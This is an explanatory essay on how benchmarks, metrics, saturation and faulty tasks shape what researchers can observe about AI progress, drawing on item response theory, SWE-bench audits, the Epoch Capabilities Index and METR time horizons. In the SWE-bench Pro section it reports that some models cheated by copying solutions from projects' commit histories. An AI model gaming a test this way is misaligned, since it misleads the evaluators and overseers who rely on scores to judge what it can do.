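# How benchmarks and performance metrics shape what researchers can observe about AI progress

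## How does a gain in capability become a number that others can see?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. The tasks can be exam questions, programming jobs or simulated office work. Companies launching a new model usually publish a table of its scores beside those of its rivals, and much of what outsiders know about AI progress comes from these tables. Governments use benchmarks too. Reuel (2025) points out in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act mentions them as indicators of whether a model carries systemic risk. Developers of models with that status have heavier obligations.

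Researchers use scores to estimate capability, meaning what a system can do under good conditions, because no instrument measures it directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because a benchmark measures an abstract quality, such as mathematical ability, only indirectly. Either scores or capability can therefore rise without the other. How far anyone can trust the public record of AI progress depends on how often this happens and how large a gain in capability could go unseen.

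### One question, from prompt to score

Here is an invented question, far easier than those in current use. If a radioactive isotope has a half-life of 8 days, what fraction of a sample remains after 24 days? The options are (A) one third, (B) one quarter, (C) one eighth and (D) one twenty-fourth. Three half-lives pass in 24 days, so the answer is C.

The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, places this question inside a standard instruction, perhaps to reason step by step and finish with a single letter. The harness also controls how long the model may work, which tools it may use and how many attempts it gets. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and a letter. A small program then searches the text for the letter, compares it with the answer key and scores the question 1 or 0. After the last question, a rule called the metric turns the system's outputs into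 a number, which here could be the share of correct answers.

These steps can go wrong in simple ways. A model that finds the right fraction but writes "one eighth" where the program expects a letter scores zero. Open-answer questions avoid that problem, but a person or program then has to decide whether two differently worded answers agree. Artificial Analysis, an organisation that ranks language models, uses a second language model to make that decision on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 open-answer questions, according to its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands to a computer, automatic checks determine whether each task passes or fails.

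A final score still has to be interpreted as a measure of some ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains, it was used for things like personality that nobody can verify directly. Reuel's example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave an 87% score on it as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning" in Claude Opus 4.5. The score may be accurate, but Reuel is not convinced that it shows graduate-level reasoning, because the test covers only three subjects and choosing the correct option does not necessarily require reasoning.

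Researchers can check whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for by comparing how models rank on different tests. Rankings should be similar on tests of the same ability and differ on tests of other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied this check to 56 benchmarks and found that rankings agreed about as well between tests of supposedly different abilities as between tests of the same one. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A higher score on a "reasoning" benchmark may therefore be good evidence that a model has improved at something, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has improved at reasoning.

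### The stages between a gain and public notice

Suppose a company trains a model that can trace a bug through a program of several hundred files, which the company's previous model could not do. For the public to learn of this ability, testers have to run the model in a way that shows it, the test has to include a task that requires it, the metric has to register the improvement, the company has to publish the result, and readers have to understand what the result means.

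A score can rise without any gain in capability. If the test questions were in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the new model may only have memorised more answers, and the public credits an improvement that never happened. Problems later in the process, when the model is being tested, mostly hide real capability. A harness that stops the model after twenty steps, or gives it no way to open files, will record a failure on work the model could have done. If testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its abilities, the score reflects the limits of their set-up more than those of the model.

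Good elicitation cannot make up for easy tasks. If every fault in the test sits in a single file, the old and new models both find them all and get the same score. Anthropic had a similar problem in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored at the top of the range on most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic therefore based its judgement of the model's ability to automate research mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

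METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into the same difficulty with its own tests. It estimates how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. But the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. It concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of recent months was real or a statistical artefact. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) still described the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

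The choice of metric also affects which gains are visible. In one Artificial Analysis test, made up of 100 tasks about long documents, an answer earns credit only if it meets every requirement in the marking scheme. A model can go from meeting three of ten requirements on a task to meeting nine without raising its score. The score therefore doesn't show partial progress, which is often the earliest sign that a full solution is coming.

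Whether a measurement is published depends on people who have reasons to withhold it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to confidential information and kept the right to redact it. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. When OpenAI released internal figures on how well its models predict text, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

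Readers can miss even what companies do publish. METR concluded that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which startled many observers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems), a commentary on the assessment, thezvi was surprised by their reaction, since people inside the companies had been saying as much in public for some time. That is one commentator's view, and an outsider might reasonably discount what a company says about its own products, but outsiders who do so will underestimate progress when the company is right.

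Withholding a result hides a gain in capability only from outsiders, but poor elicitation, easy tasks or a coarse metric can hide it from the developer as well. The developer's staff may use the model every day and suspect a gain, but have no score to confirm it.

### Equal gains, unequal scores

Even with every stage in working order, a score gives a distorted picture of the size of a gain. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around human testing, makes the distortion easy to calculate. In its simplest form, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) sets out, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

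chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the logistic curve, shaped like a flattened S. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) defines a question's difficulty as the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The table shows five hypothetical models, spaced two units of ability apart, on a test where every question has a difficulty of 0. The last two columns give the same test in multiple-choice form with four options, where a model can get a quarter of the questions right by guessing.

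| Ability | Score, open answers | Gain in points | Score, four options | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | | 26% | |
| −2 | 12% | 10 | 34% | 8 |
| 0 | 50% | 38 | 62.5% | 29 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 | 91% | 29 |
| 4 | 98% | 10 | 99% | 8 |

Each model improves on the one before by the same amount, yet scores on open answers rise by 10, 38, 38 and 10 points. A further step, from 4 to 6, would add less than 2 points. On a test of 100 questions, that is one or two more correct answers, a difference that chance alone could produce.

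The flat stretches at either end are the test's floor and ceiling, where real differences between systems no longer change the score. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the ceiling that testers can no longer tell them apart reliably. The range between floor and ceiling is narrow compared with how much language models have improved. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* observed that no single benchmark had questions easy enough to measure the abilities of GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had to combine three sets of tasks to cover both.

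Unlike in the example, questions in real tests differ in difficulty, which stretches the curve and widens the useful range, and in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that this sharpness varied about tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks it examined. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) therefore proposes reporting an estimate of ability instead of the share of correct answers. The estimate accounts for which questions a model got right, so a few correct answers to very hard questions can separate two strong models with similar percentages.

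The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so the statistician has to fix both by convention. In the example, a gain of two units multiplies the odds of success on any given question by about 7.4. We cannot tell from the mathematics whether equal gains at the bottom and top of the scale represent equal progress in any sense that matters outside the test.

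### Jumps and accelerations

"Sudden progress" can mean a jump or an acceleration. A jump is a single step equal to several years of progress at the earlier rate. An acceleration is a lasting increase in the rate of progress, with or without a large step.

Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each adds 5 points to some index of ability, or 10 points a year. In the jump scenario, one release adds 40 points, four years' worth, and later releases go back to adding 5. In the acceleration scenario, every release from the date of that jump onward adds 10. The table shows the total gain since the change.

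| Time of release | No change | Jump | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release after the change | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Six months later | 10 | 45 | 20 |
| 18 months after the first | 20 | 55 | 40 |
| 42 months after the first | 40 | 75 | 80 |

One published result is enough to show the jump. The acceleration starts with a release only 5 points better than expected, which could be noise in the test, so an observer needs several more releases to be confident. Yet within four years the acceleration has overtaken the jump.

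Raw percentages can make one look like the other. If ability in the earlier example rose by a steady two units a year, the score would gain 10 points in one year and 38 in the next. The second year would appear to contain nearly four years of progress at the earlier rate, even though ability would have grown by the same amount in both years.

METR found that capability gains at Anthropic had accelerated. It used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. With only the public models, thezvi writes, one could argue that scores jumped once, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise grew at an unchanged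 rate. In his view, the models Anthropic had trained but not released made that argument untenable.

### Why the field relies on shared tests

An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts the standard criticisms of benchmarks but still defends them. In the method it describes, researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, do anything they like with the training set, and rank the resulting models on the test set. Because rival groups share a test set, they can compare their methods directly without arguing about whose examples to use.

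Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet, where thousands of people competed for better scores. Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people make it a target, predicts that such scores will become less reliable, and to some extent they did. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the photograph-labelling benchmark behind much of the progress in computer vision. Koyejo recalls in *Compass and certificate* that the models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their ranking hardly changed.

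The Max Planck essay also describes a harder test. Researchers assembled ImageNot, a noisy collection of web images similar to ImageNet in size but little else, and trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise argues that ImageNet provides much stronger evidence about which model is better than about how often a model will err on other images.

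How far this applies to language models is less certain. Their developers train them on huge collections of web text, so outsiders don't know how much practice each model has had on material like the test, and a worse model may score higher because it had more. The essay suggests giving every model the same practice material before the test. It also warns about benchmarks that merge many tasks into one ranking, where adding some weak models can change the order at the top. Koyejo similarly says that rankings hold on a fresh and harder set of the same kind of question, but can change when a benchmark is saturated or models are trained for the test.

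Rankings also don't show the size of a gain, which matters to anyone watching for sudden progress. A model ranks first whether it is slightly better than its predecessor or several years ahead of it. Only the absolute scores show the size of the gap, and they carry over from one test to another much less well than the order does.

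## What can a benchmark still show once models score near the top?

Near the top of a test's range, even the absolute score is a poor guide to the size of a gain. If one model gets 48 of 50 questions right and its successor gets 49, the difference is only one question. But a launch table would give these results as 96% and 98%, and a reader could easily conclude that the new model makes half as many mistakes.

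If we treat the 50 questions as a random sample of possible questions, the standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n). This is 2.8 points for the first model, 2.0 for the second and 3.4 for the difference between them. Statisticians usually want a difference to be about twice its standard error before they conclude that it isn't just chance, so 2 points is far too small. Even a perfect score would have been too small an improvement, at only 4 points above the first model's. A single model with a true success rate of 97% would score 98% on about a third of such tests, 96% on about a quarter and 100% on about a fifth.

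A large gain in capability can go undetected within this range. At the usual 95% confidence level, a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.05% to 11%. Those limits are more than five units apart on the previous section's logistic scale, where each model was two units of ability ahead of the last. More questions would narrow the range. With about 560, the difference between 96% and 98% would be just large enough to be statistically significant, and testers would need somewhat fewer if they compared the two models question by question. But several of the hardest current tests have fewer than 100 tasks.

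### A statistical definition of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the differences between the top models are too small to separate from noise and their scores approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are tied well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may produce measurable differences again. The definition leaves out human performance because models can surpass it and still differ from one another.

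To measure saturation, they take the five best scores on a benchmark's leaderboard and calculate the standard error of the difference between the best and the fifth-best. The formula is the one above, except that they replace the number of questions with its square root. They then compare the observed gap with this error:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

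The index falls from 1 towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise, and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions, the gap between first and fifth was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

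Akhtar and colleagues use the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. But the ordinary formula, which uses all 500 questions, gives MATH-500 a standard error of 0.7 points and an index of about 0.14, which they would class as low saturation. When they compared the two formulas across all their benchmarks, the order from least to most saturated barely changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class.

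The index also omits half of the definition because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. As a result, it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. For example, LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79%.

With those reservations, the researchers found high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks. The share was 43% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 55% among those more than five years old. That trend is weak and could be due to chance, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered many properties together. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, though the groups still differed enough in age to make the comparison uncertain.

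Hiding the test questions made no visible difference to benchmark saturation. Secrecy keeps models from memorising the questions, but developers can still train for the style of a test, and genuine improvement can still push scores to the top of the scale. The sample contained only four private benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### Broken questions set a false ceiling

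Once models answer the easy questions reliably, only the hard ones can separate them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) expresses this in a simple model where a question is most informative when its difficulty matches the ability of the best systems, and contamination makes it less informative. The model is theoretical, but it follows the same logic as item response theory. It implies that as a benchmark matures, it depends on fewer and fewer questions to separate the systems being tested.

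The questions that the best models still fail are also the most likely to have wrong answers in the key, because models can learn to solve the sound questions but will keep being marked wrong on the faulty ones. If the key is wrong for 5 questions in 100, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. Someone who sees scores level off at 95% could conclude that progress has stopped.

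Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes and other changes from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the change, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

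In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required some detail of the solution that the description never mentioned. One task is to change the diagrams drawn by the code-checking tool pylint, but its tests import a function called "get_annotation". A programmer who fixes the problem but gives the function a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work beyond what the description covered. The original fix for one task in the mathematics library SymPy solved three problems, and the tests check all three, although the description mentions only one.

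About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best model in February 2026 was within 3 points of that. In that case, most of the apparent slowdown could have come from the tests.

But models did pass some of the faulty questions, partly through contamination. Contamination usually matters most in the middle of the scale. A model that can solve 60% of a test and has memorised a random quarter of the answers will score 70%, while a model that can solve 96% would gain only one point from the same memorisation. Contamination can matter near the top too when questions are faulty, because memory may be the only way to get them right. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's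 written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact wording for some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task's description and the correct fix, including line numbers. A high score on this benchmark therefore reflects both skill and memory, and we cannot tell from the score how much each contributes.

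Scores can therefore rise above the false ceiling. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found that the ten best systems on the official leaderboard together pass 91% of the tasks, and concluded that the benchmark has not reached a ceiling. By OpenAI's count, however, 91% means that at least one of these systems passed at least 37 of the faulty tasks. Some of those passes may be good guesses about what the tests required, but they are weak evidence of programming ability.

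Tests can also be too lenient. Another research group strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests rejected 17.7% of a typical leading system's passing solutions. Neighbouring systems on the leaderboard are usually 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Dong and colleagues found that the stronger tests reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise.

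### The replacement had the same fault

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test also drawn from the history of real software projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit and withdrew the recommendation. Automated screening followed by review with AI agents classified 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken, and a separate review by software engineers classified 249 (34.1%) as broken.

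If models failed every broken task, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Pro would be between 66% and 73%. Models had already reached 80.3%, so they must have passed many broken tasks. Some of the tasks OpenAI classed as broken have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass, which helps explain the high scores. Some models also cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

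*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but the two are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks that are too easy to pass. If 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, the highest achievable score is between 76% and 85%, and 80.3% is already in that range. Models may have reached the benchmark's limit in under a year, at a score most readers would assume is well below it.

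### FrontierMath Tier 4, from launch to saturation

Like software tests, mathematics questions with a single correct answer can contain errors. FrontierMath, one of the 60 benchmarks in the saturation study, is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In June 2026, Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected edition of the benchmark's hardest level. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

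When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, or two or three problems. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the model then solved the last problem no AI system had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

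The corrections make the early and late percentages hard to compare exactly, because the old answer key may have marked some right answers wrong. But they cannot explain much of the rise. A model that could solve the misgraded problems in 2025 should also have solved many of the correctly graded ones, and the best model at the time solved very few problems of any kind.

Tier 4 shows that a benchmark can saturate because models became able to do its tasks, and that a test can stop being useful soon after its release. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, went from almost unsolved to mostly solved even faster, though its scores depend heavily on the harness. The faster models improve, the less time a test of fixed difficulty can measure their progress.

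### Giving credit beyond a pass

When models score near the top of a benchmark, researchers usually write a harder one, but they can also get more information from the existing tasks. Many tests of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work with tools, grade each attempt as a pass or a fail. Suppose a task is to speed up a program, and an expert's version runs four times as fast as the original. If the pass mark is the expert's speedup, an agent that makes the program four times as fast gets the same result as one that makes it sixteen times as fast.

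Dong and colleagues propose a graded score that keeps this difference:

credit = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

In the example, the baseline is the original speed and the reference is the expert's speed. An agent that doubles the original speed scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that reaches sixteen times the original speed scores 2. Because the score is logarithmic, every doubling adds the same amount. Solutions that are invalid or no better than the baseline score zero. Scores are capped at 3 per task so that one extreme result can't dominate the average.

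To measure how much this recovers, they re-scored released results from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests with human entrants. They sorted the ten best models into tiers, grouping models that the test cannot separate statistically. The benchmark's own contest score gave three tiers. Converting it to a pass or fail against the median human put all ten models in one tier, although only 48% of all runs had beaten that human. Graded credit restored three tiers, or at least two on a cautious reading. The models and their work were the same each time, so the saturation here came entirely from the scoring.

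Raising the pass mark to the winning human's score separated the newer models into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every task. A mark chosen to separate those older models left the ten best newer ones tied. Each pass mark can separate models only within a narrow range of ability, so tracking progress over several years requires a scale that covers both older and newer models.

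Partial credit can also help when models score near zero. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks in unfamiliar code, splits each task into weighted criteria and limits the credit for work that misses an essential one. Four models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, fully completed between 1.0% and 3.8% of their attempts. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, with Gemini clearly ahead.

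Most tasks, however, have no natural quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and in none of the 30 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, where a bug is either fixed or not. They re-ran 13 of the Terminal-Bench tasks with four models. Three of the models tied on passes, but when all three passed a portfolio-optimisation task, one achieved a typical speedup of 10.9 times and the other two 1.3 times. Each model had only three attempts per task, so the evidence for ranking the tied models across the 13 tasks was borderline.

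Finer scoring doesn't always help either. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring already divided the top ten into four tiers, and graded credit reduced that to three because a few extreme results added noise. In the data METR uses to estimate time horizons, fewer than 4% of runs beat the human reference, so credit above that level would add little. The gain from graded credit is large mainly where many models have already passed the reference.

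### What correct solutions still reveal

When a task has no quantity to grade, researchers can still study the transcript, which records the model's reasoning, messages and tool use. Two models may fix the same bug, one by going straight to the right file and the other after an hour of failed guesses. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined whether such differences are enough to estimate how well a model would do on harder tasks.

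The researchers simulated saturation using past results. They divided models into half-year groups and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. Tasks that the three strongest older models had all solved formed the "saturated" set, and the rest formed the hard set. The prediction methods received only the newer models' correct solutions to saturated tasks, so the score itself provided no information. The researchers then used item response theory to measure each model's actual ability on the hard set.

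The most successful method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and judges the relative capability of the models that produced them. The researchers convert these judgements into an ability estimate using older models of known ability. Across 16 newer models and four subjects, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that had only the saturated scores. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of the text or having a judge grade one transcript at a time, had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was reliably better than the baseline overall.

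The baseline was easy to beat. Every score was 100%, so the scores could not distinguish the models, and the baseline gave each new model the average ability of the older ones. This amounted to assuming that progress had stopped. A forecast that extended the recent trend would have been harder to beat, so the fivefold reduction in error probably overstates how much someone who already follows the field would learn from the transcripts.

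Pairwise judging had the lowest error in all four subjects, but its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where agents work through many steps. In coding, cybersecurity and science, hiding the models' reasoning raised the error by a factor of three to four. This could seriously limit the method, because companies often keep the reasoning of their best models private. But in a separate coding test with all reasoning hidden, the method beat the baseline for six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

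The method failed badly on reasoning models, a new kind of model that several developers released in early 2025. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Judging their mathematics against that of older models produced an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models released in the same half-year. The estimates for the reasoning models were all too low, by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts roughly halved the error but left it far above that of the ordinary models.

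In 2025, the relation between how a solution looks and the ability of the model that wrote it had changed. This change seems to have caused the low estimates, rather than the size of the gain, because in the main experiment the error did not grow as models moved further beyond the strongest older one. Transcripts may therefore keep a saturated benchmark useful while models improve in familiar ways, but understate a gain that comes from a new method. Harder questions exposed the mistake in 2025. If every available test had been saturated, the low estimates might have gone uncorrected for some time.

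### How much of the levelling-off is in the test?

Leading models can stay tied without progress slowing, because several companies can improve at the same pace. The saturation index compares models at one moment, so it doesn't estimate how fast they are improving. Its finding that 29 of 60 benchmarks are saturated means that the leaders are hard to rank on those benchmarks.

A best score that stops rising is more direct evidence of a slowdown. But in the cases researchers have examined closely, much of the flattening came from the test. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 6 points in six months, while faulty tasks accounted for most of the gap between that score and 100%. The best score on its successor rose 57 points in eight months, although flawed tests and copied solutions inflated part of that gain. The ten ALE-Bench models became indistinguishable when researchers changed only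 the scoring rule.

Some of the levelling-off may still be real. LiveBench's leaders were tied at about 79%, so a perfect scorer would have clearly stood out. On SWE-bench Verified, the stricter tests moved 18 systems out of the leading group of 23 but reliably separated only one of the 153 possible pairs among those 18. These systems may be about equally good, or 500 tasks may be too few to show the difference. None of these studies estimates how much of the levelling-off across the field comes from the tests and how much from the models. Researchers tend to audit benchmarks they already suspect, so the audited cases probably exaggerate the share that comes from faulty tests.

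A plateau in the middle of a sound test's range is therefore reasonable evidence that models have stalled on that kind of task, but a plateau near the ceiling is almost no evidence either way. The best MATH-500 score is 99.2%, so even a model several years ahead of its rivals could improve on it by at most 0.8 points, or four questions.

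## Can scores from different tests be joined into one record of progress?

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to saturated in about 14 months, so a chart of its scores covers little more than a year. Earlier models would all have scored near zero, and later ones will all score near 100%. Putting several such tests side by side doesn't show whether progress sped up. If scores rise from 20% to 90% in two years on one test and in one year on the next, progress may have sped up, or the second test's questions may have been closer to one another in difficulty, so that models learned to answer them at about the same time.

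To compare progress in 2026 with progress in 2022, researchers need a scale that lasts longer than the individual tests. Epoch AI builds one by estimating how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. METR instead measures tasks by how long a person needs to complete them, a unit that does not depend on any particular benchmark.

### How shared models link old tests to new ones

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It applies the logic of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

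score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. It is steep when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard.

Suppose model A takes only an old test and scores 50%. Model B scores 88% on the old test and 12% on a new one. Model C takes only the new test and scores 50%. If both tests have a slope of 1, B's 88% places it 2 units above A. B's 12% places the new test's difficulty 2 units above B, and C's 50% places C level with that difficulty. C is therefore 4 units above A, although the two never took the same test.

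This result depends on the slopes. If the new test had a slope of 2, B's 12% would place B only 1 unit below the test's difficulty, and C would be 3 units above A. We can't determine the correct slope from one shared model, so the method needs several models that have taken both tests.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. To set the scale's zero and unit, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI uses the same approach with different units.

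On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. The best score rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The equation doesn't include dates or computing power, so it doesn't force scores to rise steadily over time. On the published scale, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On OpenAI's internal version, it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

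Combining tests does not remove their faults. SWE-bench Verified is one of the 38, and a model that could never pass its faulty tasks would score at most about 84%. Under the equation, a good enough model can reach 100%, so a score of 84% would count as a sign of limited ability, however strong the model was. Results on other tests would correct only part of this error. The newest benchmarks have a different problem. Few models do well on them at first, which leaves little data for estimating their slopes, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the program overestimates their difficulty as a result.

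A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. If Epoch added more coding tests, Claude models would probably rise in the index even if the models themselves stayed the same. Even splitting one benchmark into two would give its questions roughly double the weight.

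### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues also used their scale to look for accelerations. They fit two straight lines to the best scores over time, estimated the date where the lines meet as part of the fit, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. In their main example, a ratio of 2 or more counted as an acceleration.

They tested this on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months when every model sped up. Detection took about four times as long with four times that noise as with half of it. The method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none, and this false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

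An alarm is therefore weak evidence of an acceleration. If we put the chance of an acceleration at 50% and the method caught every real one, an alarm would raise our estimate only to 72%.

In the real data, the lines meet in April 2024. The best score rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. This is just below the method's threshold for detecting an acceleration. The date makes a real change more plausible, because the first reasoning models appeared a few months later, and every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

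### How METR measures tasks in human time

METR's measurements also suggest that progress sped up in 2024. METR measures a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Lee writes that, by this measure, GPT-3.5 could do programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, o1 could do 40-minute tasks and GPT-5 could do 3-hour tasks.

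METR has people attempt the tasks to find out how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. *How to game the METR plot* describes how the chance of success depends on the gap between the length of the task and the model's horizon. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, according to the course page *METR Time Horizons and External Capability Evaluation*, so going from 1 hour to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. We can write it as

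chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%. Here are some invented results for one model.

| Human time | Tasks | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 1 hour | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 4 hours | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20 | 5 | 25% |
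| 64 hours | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The best-fitting curve passes through all five success rates, and the 50% horizon is 4 hours. Each time the tasks get four times longer, the odds of success fall to a third of what they were. We can also use the curve to find the horizon at any other success rate, such as 42 minutes at 80%.

METR (2026) stressed in a note on the measure's limitations that a 4-hour horizon refers to 4 hours of human labour, not to how long a model can work alone. It added that models usually finish much faster than people when they succeed.

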